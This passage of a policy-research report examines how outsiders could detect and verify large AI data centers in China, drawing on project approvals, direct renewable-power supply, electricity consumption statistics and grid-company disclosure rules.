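The approvals and tenders recorded what companies intended to install but, The Decoder notes, not how they would get the chips. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that US officials doubted China could obtain that many. Nvidia argued that smuggled products could not be the basis for a large, efficient data center.

The Decoder reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, treated chip smuggling as established fact, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had denied there was any evidence of it. Kessler's view is compatible with doubts about Yiwu, because smugglers might supply many buyers with a few hundred chips each and still be unable to deliver 80,500 to one desert site. If so, the small sites were more likely to get their chips than the large one.

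Companies also had reasons to exaggerate. A developer who wants land and support from a county government will make a better impression by listing the most advanced chips than by listing the ones it can buy. Filing a project is cheap, and a company that later installs weaker chips, or none, may lose little. As with the contracts for millions of racks in Ulanqab, I would treat the number of chips as an upper limit until there is evidence of delivery.

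Power records could have provided a useful check. A site drawing 135 megawatts would need a substation of a recognizable size. Two 150 MVA transformers, the type planned for Guangling, would be enough, with a firm capacity of 142 megawatts. An environmental report form for a substation of this size in Yiwu would suggest that the developer was serious. If the site's only supply were a few small transformers, the 80,500 chips listed in the approval could not be running there.

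### What happened to the sites afterwards

The approvals can't show whether Yiwu ever received its chips, and the sites' later history is much less clear than their plans. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps was still building data centers in the region in 2025, but nobody has shown how many of them, if any, were among Bloomberg's 39.

A filing from the same part of Xinjiang has the same problem. In 2025, the Corps' Thirteenth Division approved a 50-megawatt solar plant with batteries for a computing park in Xinxing city. The plant will connect to the park's 35-kilovolt substation. A connection at that voltage normally serves tens of megawatts at most, so unless the park also has a larger supply, it is far too small to host a project like Yiwu's. The park could be one of the smaller sites or unrelated to them.

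The project codes offer a more systematic way to find out. Each of the 39 projects should have one, and companies are supposed to report when construction starts, how it progresses and when it finishes. Projects approved in the last quarter of 2024 are now reaching the two-year point at which those with no reported construction should be classed as abnormal. Someone who saved the codes in 2025 could check all 39 if they could still access the platform, but foreign access to Chinese records has become less dependable. A status of "completed" would mean only that the developer had reported the building finished. It would not show whether the halls held any chips, or whether those chips were Huawei's.

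## Data centers supplied directly by wind, solar and storage projects

The solar plant in Xinxing will send its power directly to a computing park. The central government now encourages this arrangement, which takes two main forms. In a direct green connection, a private line runs from a wind or solar plant to a user. In an integrated project, developers plan, build and run the power plant, lines, batteries and user's site as one system. Many projects are both. A data center supplied this way buys less electricity through the grid, so it might be harder to find in the grid's records, but the wind or solar farm it needs has its own approvals.

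### The national rules

The NDRC and the National Energy Administration set the rules for connecting renewable plants directly to a single user in May 2025, in the notice *关于有序推动绿电直连发展有关事项的通知*. Any company except a grid company may invest, including private firms. The user is normally responsible for the project, though a power company or a joint venture may own the plant.

Most of these projects keep a connection to the public grid, though a project can also be entirely off the grid. In a connected project, the plant has to be on the user's side of the boundary with the public grid, and the grid company bills the whole project as one customer from a meter at that boundary. Other meters inside the project record generation, storage and the power the user takes from its own plant. The developer decides how much grid capacity to apply for and must then stay within it.

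A project may connect at up to 220 kilovolts, or 330 in some regions. Connecting at that maximum requires a special safety assessment, which the provincial energy department and the NEA's regional office organize with the grid company. Our 300-megawatt cluster would probably need one.

The integrated plan would be the most useful document for an outsider. It covers the plant, the load, the private line and the grid connection, and the developer has to use it to justify the size of the load. Provincial officials count the wind and solar capacity in their development plans, and the line has to go into provincial or city plans for energy and land. The usual approvals and filings still apply. But the notice doesn't require anyone to publish the integrated plan or a list of projects.

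By the end of September 2026, officials had approved 12 direct connections for computing facilities, more than a tenth of all direct connections, according to *全国已批复算力设施绿电直连项目12个* (2026), an article in the overseas edition of People's Daily. The article gives the NEA's count but doesn't name the projects. China Youth Daily reported in November that Ulanqab alone has approved 14 direct connections. Unless the two counts use different definitions, some of Ulanqab's must be for other industries.

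### Pilots at a gigawatt

The central government wants much larger projects of this kind. The National Development and Reform Commission and three other agencies signed the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy*, dated April 8, 2026. It calls for pilots that pair AI computing sites of about one gigawatt with dedicated energy systems, as China Policy explains in *the AI+ energy action plan*. Each site would be more than three times the size of our cluster.

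According to China Energy News, the plan also encourages computing facilities to install batteries that help stabilize the grid, and it proposes exploring direct supply from nuclear power and hydrogen. Nuclear supply would make a site's load easier to estimate because reactors run at close to full power for most of the year. A working project in Ulanqab shows that wind and solar plants do not.

### The Zhongjin base in Ulanqab

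Zhongjin Data, a data-center operator, opened China's first project to supply a data center directly with renewable power and storage in July 2025. *45MW/180MWh!全国首个数据中心源网荷储一体化绿电直供项目投运* (2025), an article from Inner Mongolia's solar industry association (内蒙古太阳能行业协会), describes 200 megawatts of wind, 100 megawatts of solar and a battery that can supply 45 megawatts for four hours. The data center is planned to have 12 buildings and about 25,000 cabinets. Once complete, the wind and solar plant should supply 848 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 38.74 percent of the site's needs.

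The whole site will use 2.19 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to 碳索储能网, an energy-storage news site. The two figures are consistent, and they convert as follows:

- 2.19 billion kWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 250 megawatts of average load
- 848 million kWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 97 megawatts from the site's own plant
- 250 − 97 = 153 megawatts from elsewhere, on average

The first result is a round number, probably because someone multiplied a design load of 250 megawatts by the number of hours in a year. It is therefore likely to be the most the site could use rather than a forecast. It is still a better guide to the site's power use than the number of cabinets. At the official 2.5 kilowatts each, 25,000 cabinets would have only 62.5 megawatts of IT power.

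The site still needs a large grid connection because, on a calm night, the battery could cover only 45 of the 250 megawatts, and only for four hours. Zhongjin buys some green power on the market and relies on the public grid as its last resort. China Policy reports that the base also times its work to match supply, running AI training at midday, when solar output peaks, and data backup at night, when the wind is strong, which makes more than 30 percent of its capacity flexible.

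That flexibility could reduce the connection, but not enough to hide the site. If Zhongjin could switch off 30 percent of the load whenever the wind dropped, it would still need 175 megawatts from the grid once the battery was empty, well above the 100-megawatt threshold for a large computing load.

The energy the site buys from the grid could fall much more than the capacity of its grid connection. Data centers in the northwest reach only 30 percent of their planned load by their fifth year, according to Yue Hao, a State Grid Jibei engineer whose findings China Policy summarizes. At 30 percent, the Zhongjin base would draw 75 megawatts, less than its own plant's average output. On a windy day, the meter at the site boundary could record almost no power from the grid while all the servers were running.

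### The Horinger project

The green supply project for the Horinger cluster has a longer but less informative public record. China Daily's *Hohhot's new energy sector boosts industrial transformation* (2024) reports that officials approved it at the end of 2023. The state power company Huadian built the first phase, which connects 360 megawatts of wind and solar to the data centers by a dedicated line. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that green power made up 43 percent of the data centers' supply and that the second and third phases would raise this to more than 86 percent.

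None of these reports gives the data centers' load, but it can be estimated from the share of their electricity that the first phase supplies. If the first phase has the same ratio of average output to capacity as the Zhongjin plant, about 32 percent, it supplies an average of 116 megawatts. If that is 43 percent of what the data centers use, they draw about 270 megawatts. A ratio of 25 percent would lower the estimate to 209 megawatts, and 40 percent would raise it to 335.

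Foreign researchers already track the power plants that supply data centers. Global Energy Monitor, which keeps open databases of power plants, gives the capacity (300 megawatts), owner and operator of the Inner Mongolia Horinger Data Center Cluster wind farm. Its entry for the Inner Mongolia Horinger Data Center Cluster wind and solar farm adds 60 megawatts of solar and the name of the village. The wind entry lists the project as not yet under construction, but Xinhua's *Green energy-powered data center clusters burgeoning in N China's Inner Mongolia* (2026) includes photographs of its turbines from June 2026. Outsiders should therefore check the tracker against recent news or satellite images.

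The project's name identifies the cluster but not the data centers the line supplies. Xinhua's photographs also show China Mobile's data center and a bank's data center under construction, but the captions don't link either to the supply project. If several companies share the 270 megawatts, each site could be below the threshold for a large computing load.

### Why generating capacity is a poor guide to load

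Xinhua reports that Ulanqab has approved more than 1,000 megawatts of wind and solar for direct connections since the Zhongjin project. If 1,000 megawatts of this were wind with a capacity factor (average output divided by maximum output) of 35 percent, it would produce 350 megawatts on average.

The average load of the users could still be far above or below 350 megawatts. Under the 2025 rules, a grid-connected project must use at least 60 percent of the power its plant could generate, and that power must cover at least 30 percent of the user's consumption. Those two limits allow a wide range for the same wind farm:

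- If the user took only 60 percent of the output and needed nothing else, its load would average 210 megawatts.
- If it took all the output and this covered 38.74 percent of its needs, as planned at the Zhongjin base, its load would average 903 megawatts.
- If the output covered only the minimum 30 percent, its load would average 1,167 megawatts.

The highest result is more than five times the lowest. Using the wind farm's 1,000 megawatts as the load could overestimate a small user's load almost fivefold and underestimate a large user's.

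The error can be even bigger for solar plants, which produce nothing at night. In May 2026, a 500-megawatt solar plant began supplying Zhongwei's cloud base directly, according to Huanqiu. At a capacity factor of 20 percent, which is reasonable for the region, the plant would average 100 megawatts, about a third of the 313.5-megawatt load of the city's cloud industry.

| Project | Generating capacity | Average output | Data-center load | Named in the record |
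|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhongjin base, Ulanqab | 300 MW, wind and solar | 97 MW, planned | 250 MW, design | Data-center operator |
| Horinger, first phase | 360 MW, wind and solar | About 116 MW, estimated | About 270 MW, estimated | Power company and cluster |
| Zhongwei cloud base | 500 MW, solar | About 100 MW, estimated | 313.5 MW, whole city | The cloud base |

### Whether these projects are easier to find

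Direct supply will usually make a large computing load easier to find, as long as the site keeps its grid connection. Power from a site's own wind farm still has to pass through transformers before it reaches the servers. At the Zhongjin base in Ulanqab, it enters through the base's own substation. Such a substation has to be large enough for the site's full demand, so an outsider could estimate the load from the substation's environmental report form. The wind and solar farms add records that an ordinary data center would not have.

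Those records vary in how clearly they point to a data center. The form *中联云港新荣150MW风电项目* (路, 2025) covers a 150-megawatt wind farm in Datong's Xinrong district. The project's name contains Zhonglian Yungang, very probably the longer name of the data-center operator Zhonglian Data. The wind farm's owner, 山西中云智新新能源科技有限公司, also has nearly the same name as the developer of the Yanggao substation, so the Yanggao form's mistaken mention of Xinrong may be text the developer copied from a related project. The Xinrong form would be a good lead because it gives the wind farm's exact coordinates and project code, although the project's name doesn't show which data center will get the power.

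Other projects in the same city are much harder to connect to a user. In July 2026, Datong's environment bureau (大同市生态环境局, 2026) posted a plan to build private 110- and 220-kilovolt lines, collection stations and storage for a "green power park". The notice describes about 40 kilometers of lines but doesn't name anyone who will use the electricity. The park will also have a 300-megawatt solar plant. The plant's form, 山西华睿新能源有限公司's *大同经开区绿电园区基础设施配套300MW光伏建设项目* (2026), leaves the coordinates and contact person blank.

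That form is dated February 2026, a month before the Guangling form, which included both. The omissions in Datong therefore probably depend more on the developer than on a new policy at the bureau. They hardly matter here, because the solar plant will cover more than eight square kilometers.

In Ulanqab's Huade county, 内蒙古域潇蒙达绿能有限公司 plans an integrated project with sixty 10-megawatt wind turbines, which would average 210 megawatts at a capacity factor of 35 percent. The region's environment department approved the project's environmental report in *关于内蒙古域潇蒙达绿能有限公司化德县60万千瓦源网荷储一体化项目环境影响报告书的批复* (2026). The project description covers the turbines and the land but doesn't identify the user, which could be a data center or a factory. The approval says the project's substation needs a separate assessment, and that filing might show where the power will go.

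Wind and solar approvals also tend to come too late to give early warning. Under the single-user rules that the Inner Mongolia Energy Bureau issued in January 2026, local officials may approve a wind or solar plant for a new data center only after construction of the data center has begun and the investment appears in official statistics. If the plant is late, the developer can arrange temporary supply from the grid company, so the servers could be running before the plant is finished. Unlike contracts for racks, however, an approval under these rules is good evidence that the data center is more than a proposal.

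Wind and solar quota allocations are another possible source. In 2024, the Inner Mongolia government promised quotas to AI computing centers that cost at least 10 billion yuan and have more than 10 exaflops of capacity, once they are operating. If officials published the recipients' names, outsiders would have a list of the region's largest AI sites.

New rules for shared projects will make individual users harder to identify. In 2026 the central government extended direct connections to groups of users, who share green power through a single line, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026). The Inner Mongolia Energy Bureau's version, issued in September, gives priority to computing and to new industries such as green hydrogen. A joint venture will normally run each project, and its name might not identify any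 of the users. A record of a 300-megawatt connection might therefore not show whether it serves one computing cluster or a small data center and a neighboring hydrogen plant.

The grid company must install a separate meter for each user in a shared project, and the rules forbid unmetered use. The state will therefore know how much power each user takes, but an outsider would see only the project as a whole.

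A site with no grid connection would not appear in the grid company's records, but one that ran our 300-megawatt cluster on wind alone would be very easy to see from above. Even with perfect storage, it would need at least 857 megawatts of turbines at a capacity factor of 35 percent, or 86 turbines of the size planned in Huade. To get through a single day without wind, it would need 7,200 megawatt-hours of storage, 40 times as much as the Zhongjin base has.

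## Electricity consumption statistics

When our 300-megawatt cluster starts running, the grid company meters its electricity, and the reading should end up somewhere in China's official statistics. These statistics are therefore based on actual use, while approvals and transformer sizes show the power a developer planned for, which can be several times the real load. But statisticians add each meter's reading to thousands of others before an outsider sees a number.

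### What the government publishes

The official category closest to data centers is internet data services. The NEA publishes a national total for it every month, two to four weeks after the month ends. The latest release, *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), came out on November 23. It reports consumption of 9.9 billion kilowatt-hours in October, 34.7 percent more than a year earlier, and 89.2 billion in the first ten months, up 40.8 percent. It gives no provincial figures.

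Growth was even faster in the first half of the year. The category used 49.4 billion kilowatt-hours in those six months, up 44 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026). An official at the China Electricity Council told Xinhua that this was close to the total for all of 2024. The category used 9.9 billion kilowatt-hours in July, according to China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026), the same as in October. Data centers need more cooling in July, so the servers probably used more electricity in October than in July.

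The NEA receives more frequent data than it publishes. Its survey rules, *能源行业监测统计调查制度* (2018), require energy companies to send it daily and monthly reports. The rules list State Grid and Southern Grid but not Inner Mongolia Power Group. Unless a later version has added that company, the figures for Ulanqab and Horinger presumably reach the NEA by another route.

### Two totals that don't match

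The NEA also announced a much larger figure in May 2026. It said that China's computing centers had used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, or 1.6 percent of national consumption, and that it expected them to use 800 billion in 2030. In *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*, 廖 (2026) reported the announcement from a meeting in Shenzhen. The NEA repeated the forecast on October 30, according to 孙 and 杨 (2026) in *“十五五”全国算力用电量预计年均新增1000亿千瓦时以上*.

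These figures can't cover the same consumption as the internet data services category. The growth rates in the November release imply that this category used about 63.4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first ten months of 2025, including 7.35 billion in October. Two more months at October's rate would bring the year's total to about 78 billion, less than half of 170 billion.

Different definitions explain much of the gap. The National Bureau of Statistics' classification of modern services, *现代服务业统计分类*, defines internet data services (code 6450) as big-data processing, cloud storage, cloud computing, blockchain and similar services. Hosting other companies' servers falls under code 6550, telecom services under 6311 to 6319, and commercial banks under 6621. The internet data services category therefore describes a type of business. The NEA's term "computing center" seems to describe a type of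 facility, whatever business its owner is in, though 廖 doesn't report the NEA's definition.

Two of the three largest electricity users in the Yangzhou park are very probably China Telecom and China Mobile. If the local supply company records them as telecom businesses, most of the park's electricity could be missing from the figures for internet data services. An AI company that trains models in its own data center is harder to classify, because software development and engineering research also have their own codes.

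The totals are also inconsistent over time. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Horinger New Area put data-center consumption at 150 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, only 20 billion below the NEA's figure for 2025. But consumption by internet data services alone grew by about 28 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025. If all these numbers were right, data centers outside that category would have used less power in 2025 than in 2023, which is hard to believe given how many companies were building them. The estimates for 2023 and 2025 probably cover different sets of facilities.

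### Whether one cluster would show nationally

Suppose our cluster runs at 80 percent of its 300 megawatts for the first half of 2026:

- 300 MW × 80% = 240 MW on average
- 240 MW × 4,344 hours = 1.04 billion kWh
- 1.04 billion ÷ 49.4 billion = 2.1% of internet data services
- 1.04 billion ÷ 15.1 billion = 7% of the category's growth

Without the cluster, the category would have grown by 41 percent instead of 44. An outsider could notice the difference only by knowing in advance that growth should have been 41 percent, and nobody can forecast it that closely. Growth fell from 40.1 percent in July to 34.7 percent in October, a drop of 5.4 percentage points that the NEA's release doesn't explain. Our cluster would have added only about 2.4 points in October.

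Rounding is also a problem because the NEA reports the monthly figure to the nearest 0.1 billion kilowatt-hours, equivalent to an average load of 134 megawatts over a 31-day month. A cluster drawing 240 megawatts would therefore change the published figure by 0.1 or 0.2 billion kilowatt-hours.

One of the government's planned one-gigawatt pilots would be more visible. At 80 percent load, it would have accounted for 23 percent of the category's growth in the first half of 2026. But an outsider who saw the jump couldn't tell whether it came from one site or from 50 smaller ones.

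### Local figures

The same cluster would be much easier to see in a city's figures. *前10月全社会用电量同比增长3.7% 制造业不断向新而行* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, puts Gui'an's data center consumption at 3.367 billion kilowatt-hours from January to October 2026, up 41.37 percent. Huanqiu reports that Shenzhen's data centers used 273 million kilowatt-hours between May 1 and May 27, up 20.12 percent. The table compares our cluster, at an average of 240 megawatts, with these figures and the Yangzhou park's.

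| Published figure | Average load | Growth in average load | Our cluster against the total | Our cluster against the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet data services, national, January–June 2026 | 11,400 MW | 3,470 MW | 2.1% | 7% |
| Data centers, Gui'an, January–October 2026 | 461 MW | 135 MW | 52% | 1.8 times |
| Data centers, Shenzhen, May 1–27, 2026 | 421 MW | 71 MW | 57% | 3.4 times |
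| Yangzhou big data park, 2025 | 143 MW | 92 MW | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |

Local figures can also rule out some large new loads. Over those ten months, Gui'an's data centers together drew an average of 135 megawatts more than a year earlier, so no new site there can have averaged 240 megawatts unless existing users cut back sharply. A cluster that opened in September is still possible, because two months at 240 megawatts would make up only 36 percent of the growth. A large site that was still mostly empty is also possible.

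Gui'an's figures may even contain the trace of a new site. The district's information sector used 1.922 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 71 percent. If that figure and the ten-month one cover the same users, subtracting one from the other gives the load from July to October. The growth rates then give the loads for 2025:

| Period | Average load |
|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 259 MW |
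| July–October 2025 | 426 MW |
| January–June 2026 | 442 MW |
| July–October 2026 | 490 MW |

Between the first half of 2025 and the following four months, the average load rose by 167 megawatts, far more than in either of the later period-to-period changes. Summer cooling can't explain much of this rise, since the load stayed high the following winter. One or two large sites may have opened in the middle of 2025. Huawei's A4 substation, which has 190 megawatts of firm capacity and an environmental form dated March 2024, could have supplied a rise this large, but the consumption figures don't link the rise to Huawei.

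"Information sector" and "data centers" may refer to different groups of users. If so, part of the jump comes from subtracting figures that don't match. An outsider would need the monthly series for one of the two groups to settle this.

Many places publish how fast electricity consumption grew but not the amount consumed. 央视新闻 reports that internet data services in Jiangsu used 23.15 percent more electricity in October 2026 than a year earlier and accounted for over 30 percent of the growth across all industries. Guangdong's 307 data centers used 18.48 percent more in the first four months of 2026, according to Huanqiu, and consumption in Shenzhen's Guangming district rose 85.31 percent in May. An increase like Guangming's could come from a single new data center, but without the amount, readers can't tell whether it added 5 megawatts or 100. The count of 307 shows that someone in Guangdong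 has a list of data centers matched to their electricity use.

The NEA's figures for the computing hubs have the same gap. Huanqiu reports that consumption in the eight hubs grew by about 39.5 percent a year over three years. The Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub grew by 33.3 percent a year and the Inner Mongolia hub by 66.5 percent, which multiplied Inner Mongolia's consumption by 4.6 over the period. Rack counts suggest that Horinger and Ulanqab's Jining park drew at most about 400 megawatts at the end of 2023. If their load had then grown at the Inner Mongolia hub's rate, it would have risen by around 270 megawatts in the first year and 450 in the second. In a place growing that fast, our cluster's load could be mistaken for a few months of ordinary growth.

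The public figure for northern Hebei, State Grid Jibei's area, is data centers' share of electricity use. Yicai Global puts it at more than 10 percent, compared with 1.6 percent nationally for computing centers. If the area used 100 billion kilowatt-hours a year, our cluster's 2.1 billion would be 2.1 percent of that total and at most about a fifth of the data centers' use. The cluster would be 0.02 percent of national electricity consumption.

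The high share also means that growth in data centers' electricity use would noticeably affect the area's total consumption, even if the grid company doesn't publish their use separately. If it grew at the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub's rate, it would add about 3.3 percentage points a year to the growth of all electricity use in northern Hebei. By comparison, China's total consumption grew 5 percent in 2025, according to 中国信息报's *2025年全社会用电量首超10万亿千瓦时* (2026).

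These local figures come from news reports that cover different groups of users and different periods, ten months for Gui'an and 27 days for Shenzhen. No province or city is known to have stopped providing them, but it would be hard to notice if one had, because officials give the figures to reporters rather than publishing them on a regular schedule.

### What the statistics miss

A cluster that began running on October 1, 2026 would first have been counted in a published national figure on November 23, 53 days later. A three-month training run started that day would have been more than half finished by then. Shenzhen's May figure appeared within days, but it too covered electricity that data centers had already used. Outsiders have to rely on plans and filings for early warning. Consumption figures are more useful for checking whether a site in those records ever started up.

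The law also limits how detailed official statistics can be. Article 28 of the Statistics Law forbids anyone to disclose survey data that could identify a single respondent. The National Data Administration quotes the article in its survey rules, *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025). In a county with only one data center, the county total for data center electricity use would reveal that company's consumption, so a statistician who followed the rule could not release it. Outsiders would benefit most from figures for those counties. Gui'an and Shenzhen have enough data centers to avoid the problem.

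Some data centers share a meter with offices or other users. Three Beijing researchers, Wang, Han and Wei, point out in *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (2025) that grid companies can't reliably separate the consumption of these data centers. They propose linking each registered data center to its meter. This problem mostly affects small sites. Our cluster would normally have a dedicated substation, but the problem could still matter if a large industrial company put the servers on its own site, behind the same meter as its factory. A private line from a wind farm creates a similar gap if the local figure counts only electricity from the public grid.

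Classification is a bigger problem for a site of this size. If the supply company recorded our cluster under manufacturing, it would make up 0.03 percent of the 5,637 billion kilowatt-hours that Chinese industry used in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 2 percent of the electricity used by internet data services. This could happen without deception, for example if a carmaker used the cluster to train driving software. A developer might also find it easy to hide the cluster deliberately. Wang and colleagues write that Chinese grid companies usually become involved only when a data center needs a connection, and then depend on the power demand the user declares instead of technical details such as the number of racks. If grid companies also rely on the user to declare its industry, a false entry could keep the cluster out of the internet data services category.

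Weather adds more noise to the broader totals. Household consumption in October 2026 was 6.4 percent lower than a year earlier, mainly because October 2025 had been unusually hot in eastern and central China. The drop was about 7.4 billion kilowatt-hours, 41 times what our cluster would use in a month.

### Estimates of the national total

Estimates of how much electricity China's data centers use differ widely. For 2024, the International Energy Agency's estimate is 100 billion kilowatt-hours, according to Yuan, while Goldman Sachs put consumption at 200 billion in early 2025. *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China’s Power Grid* (Du, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports an S&P Global figure of 140 billion for 2024. Official figures also conflict. Yuan cites a report on the State Council's website that gives 200 billion for 2020, and later government figures that give 77 billion for 2022. Consumption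 can't have fallen by more than half while the industry was expanding, so the method or the definition must have changed.

The 77 billion for 2022 and the NEA's 170 billion for 2025 look like parts of one series. They imply growth of about 30 percent a year, which is plausible given that the hubs were growing by 39.5 percent. The 150 billion estimate for 2023 doesn't fit between them, because consumption would have had to nearly double in a year and then almost level off.

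Forecasts for 2030 differ even more. The forecast in Wood Mackenzie's *China's AI boom to drive data centre power demand to 774 TWh* is close to the NEA's 800 billion kWh. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology expects more than 700 billion kWh in its high-growth case, according to Xiao Yao's *算电协同发展的现实约束与破解之道* (2026). Selvaraju and colleagues expect only 289 billion kWh.

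| Forecaster | Starting point, billion kWh | 2030, billion kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Selvaraju and colleagues | About 121 in 2025, implied by their growth rate | 289 |
| Government figures cited by Yuan | 150–200 in 2025 | 400 |
| S&P Global | 140 in 2024 | About 418, at its growth rate of 20% a year |
| Goldman Sachs | 200 in early 2025 | Almost 600 |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, high-growth case | – | More than 700 |
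| Wood Mackenzie | About 190, implied by a fourfold increase | 774 |
| NEA | 170 in 2025 | 800 |

BloombergNEF, an energy research company, expects consumption to reach 400 billion kilowatt-hours only in 2035, Du and colleagues report.

Selvaraju and colleagues' forecast is low partly because they count only projects that companies have already announced, and they expect more to follow. They expect China to have 60 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, while the NEA forecasts an average of 91 gigawatts, about 50% more. If the NEA is right, developers have yet to announce much of what they will build by then.

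Forecasts have also risen quickly. A year before its 774 billion forecast, Wood Mackenzie expected 479 billion kilowatt-hours, according to TechRadar's *China’s data centres will reportedly use more power than South Korea*. The higher forecasts now look more likely. To reach 800 billion, computing centers would have to use 36 percent more electricity each year, or about 62 billion kilowatt-hours more in 2026. Internet data services, a category with slightly less than half of the consumption, are on course to add about 31 billion this year, half of the required increase. The NEA's forecast is therefore at least consistent with this year's growth, although October's rate of 34.7 percent was already slightly below the 36 percent needed.

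This uncertainty rules out a simple check on an AI agreement, in which an inspector would subtract the consumption of all declared data centers from an independent estimate of the national data center total and investigate what was using the rest. The S&P and Goldman Sachs figures for 2024 differ by 60 billion kilowatt-hours, as much as 28 clusters like ours would use in a year. To reveal a single undeclared cluster, the total for 2025 would have to be accurate to within about 1 percent.

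## What the grid companies hold and do not publish

National statistics can't reveal an individual undeclared cluster, but the grid company that supplies it meters the site and has kept a file on it since the developer asked for power. That file would answer many questions about the cluster's size and timing, which outsiders can only estimate from transformers and news reports. The grid company shares some of the file with other companies that trade electricity and keeps the rest to itself. Even the full file would leave out some of what an inspector would most like to know, such as what the servers are doing.

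### Six records and what each would show

The connection application would give the earliest warning. Anyone who could read the application for our 300-megawatt cluster would learn its size, location and owner, usually before work on the substation began.

For the connection design study, engineers work out which nearby stations could carry the new load and what would happen if a line or transformer failed. The study normally includes the developer's schedule for adding load. That schedule would be useful in Gui'an, where Huawei's environmental forms cover eight transformers at each site but don't show when the company will need the last five.

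Contracted capacity is the transformer capacity a user has signed up for. For a dedicated substation, the environmental report form already gives much the same number. An outsider would learn more from the user's maximum demand, which is the highest average load the meter records over a short interval, usually 15 minutes. In the Yangzhou park, maximum demand would show how much of their 520 MVA the three largest users had ever needed.

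Grid planners also forecast the peak load at each substation so they can order transformers in time. If a forecast rose from 80 megawatts one year to 380 the next, the most likely cause would be one large new user, even if the planners didn't name it.

A network model is a computer description of the grid's lines, transformers, power plants and loads, which engineers use to calculate how power flows. Anyone who knows the flows can work out a load without reading its meter:

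- load = power flowing in − power flowing out − losses

At first, the two data-center substations in Guangling will share a chain of lines between the Huquan and Shizhuang grid stations. If 190 megawatts entered the chain from Huquan and 160 from Shizhuang, and nothing else in between drew power, the data center would be using about 350 megawatts, minus small losses.

Meter readings would show the most. At 15-minute intervals, one meter produces 35,040 readings a year, enough to show when the first servers started and how quickly the halls filled. The readings might also hint at the site's purpose. A long training run tends to keep a cluster's load high and steady for weeks, while a chatbot service's load rises and falls with its users' daily activity. If a company did both on one site, the two patterns would be harder to tell apart.

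### Three tiers of disclosure

Companies that trade electricity need to know a good deal about the grid and about each other. The NEA's *电力市场信息披露基本规则* (2024), the basic rules on disclosure in electricity markets, took effect on January 31, 2024, and run for five years. They divide information into three tiers:

- "Public" information (公众信息) is for everyone.
- "Open" information (公开信息) is for market members: the generators, retailers, users and storage operators that trade, plus the grid companies and market operators.
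- "Specific" information (特定信息) is for particular members, such as the two sides of a contract.

Only market members can see a user's transformer capacity, which belongs to the middle tier, "open information." An outsider could reasonably expect from that name to find it online.

A large user's details fall into all three tiers. Anyone may see its full name, registration number, industry and business scope. Market members may also see its city, voltage, transformer capacity and maximum demand. Only particular members may see its consumption, its readings by time of day and its expected demand for the coming month, quarter and year.

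| Record | Who may see it under the market rules | Closest thing an outsider can read |
|---|---|---|
| Connection application | Not in any tier | The substation's environmental report form, posted later |
| Connection design study | Not in any tier | Occasional details in reviewers' comments on a form |
| Contracted capacity and maximum demand | Market members | Transformer sizes in the form |
| Load forecast for each substation | Not in any tier; members see system-wide forecasts | Provincial plans and news of new substations |
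| Network model | Parts of it, for market members | News of new lines and substations |
| Meter readings | The user, and others with its consent | Monthly totals for internet data services |

A wind-farm owner registered in Inner Mongolia's market could therefore look for users in Ulanqab with more than about 105 MVA of transformer capacity, the equivalent of 100 megawatts, and then check which of them are data-center companies. This search is far better than any open to an outsider, but it would still miss some sites. Users disclose these details only after they register to trade, which is too late for early warning. A user that lets the grid company buy power on its behalf may not be registered. In regions where the market can't yet meet every requirement, companies can report the gap to the NEA instead of publishing the data.

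Members must sign a confidentiality commitment before using the platform, and the rules forbid them to leak information from it. An outsider who got the list from a generating company would no longer be working from open documents, and the company could face penalties.

The public tier may still help trace owners. A user has to disclose its ownership links with other market members, including when one shareholder controls more than half of both companies. So far, only Volcano Cloud (Datong)'s name connects it with ByteDance. If another ByteDance company traded in the same market, the two should have to declare their common owner.

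The rules also entitle market members to some information about the network. Each year they receive a diagram of the main lines at 500 kilovolts and above, but our cluster would connect one voltage level lower, so the diagram would not show its connection. They also see schedules for new transmission equipment and, each day, the average flows on "important" lines and transformers. The rules don't define "important", so it is unclear whether a 220-kilovolt line to one data center would qualify.

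Some Chinese markets set a separate price for each node, or connection point, on the grid. Members of those markets can see every node's price and a set of "node allocation factors" in two-hour blocks. If these factors divide the system's load among the nodes, as their name suggests, members could use them to estimate the load at each substation. In a province with a total load of 50,000 megawatts, a factor of 0.6 percent would mean 300 megawatts at one node.

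Market members can ask for additions to the list of disclosed information. Other members then have seven working days to comment, and the NEA or its regional office decides. The rules don't include the same procedure for outsiders.

Disclosed data must stay available for at least two years, and Gansu's draft spot market rules set the same period. Market operators must also seal more detailed records for five years, including actual loads, metering data and the model they used to set prices, and nobody may lawfully alter them. If China agreed to admit inspectors, they should ask for this archive first. Someone who hid a cluster in 2026 might produce a convincing declaration in 2030, but would also have to falsify four years of sealed data that engineers had already used to bill customers and run the grid. Chinese institutions would still control the archive, so the inspectors would need a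 way to check that nobody had altered the records.

Regulators also receive some of this information. The *电力企业信息报送规定* (2024), which sets out what power companies report to government, requires transmission companies to describe their grid's structure and how its main corridors are operating. The reports go to the NDRC, the NEA and provincial authorities, whose officials must protect any state or commercial secrets in them.

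### What grid companies publish about spare capacity

State Grid's city companies publish spare-capacity figures for voltages up to 220 kilovolts. An outsider who saved each edition could look for sudden changes. If the spare capacity at a 220-kilovolt substation falls from 200 megawatts to 20, someone has probably reserved or begun to use the other 180.

A large new load might appear in Suzhou's table of the room left for generators as more spare capacity instead of less. A new data center uses power on the spot, so it can increase the room for solar panels nearby.

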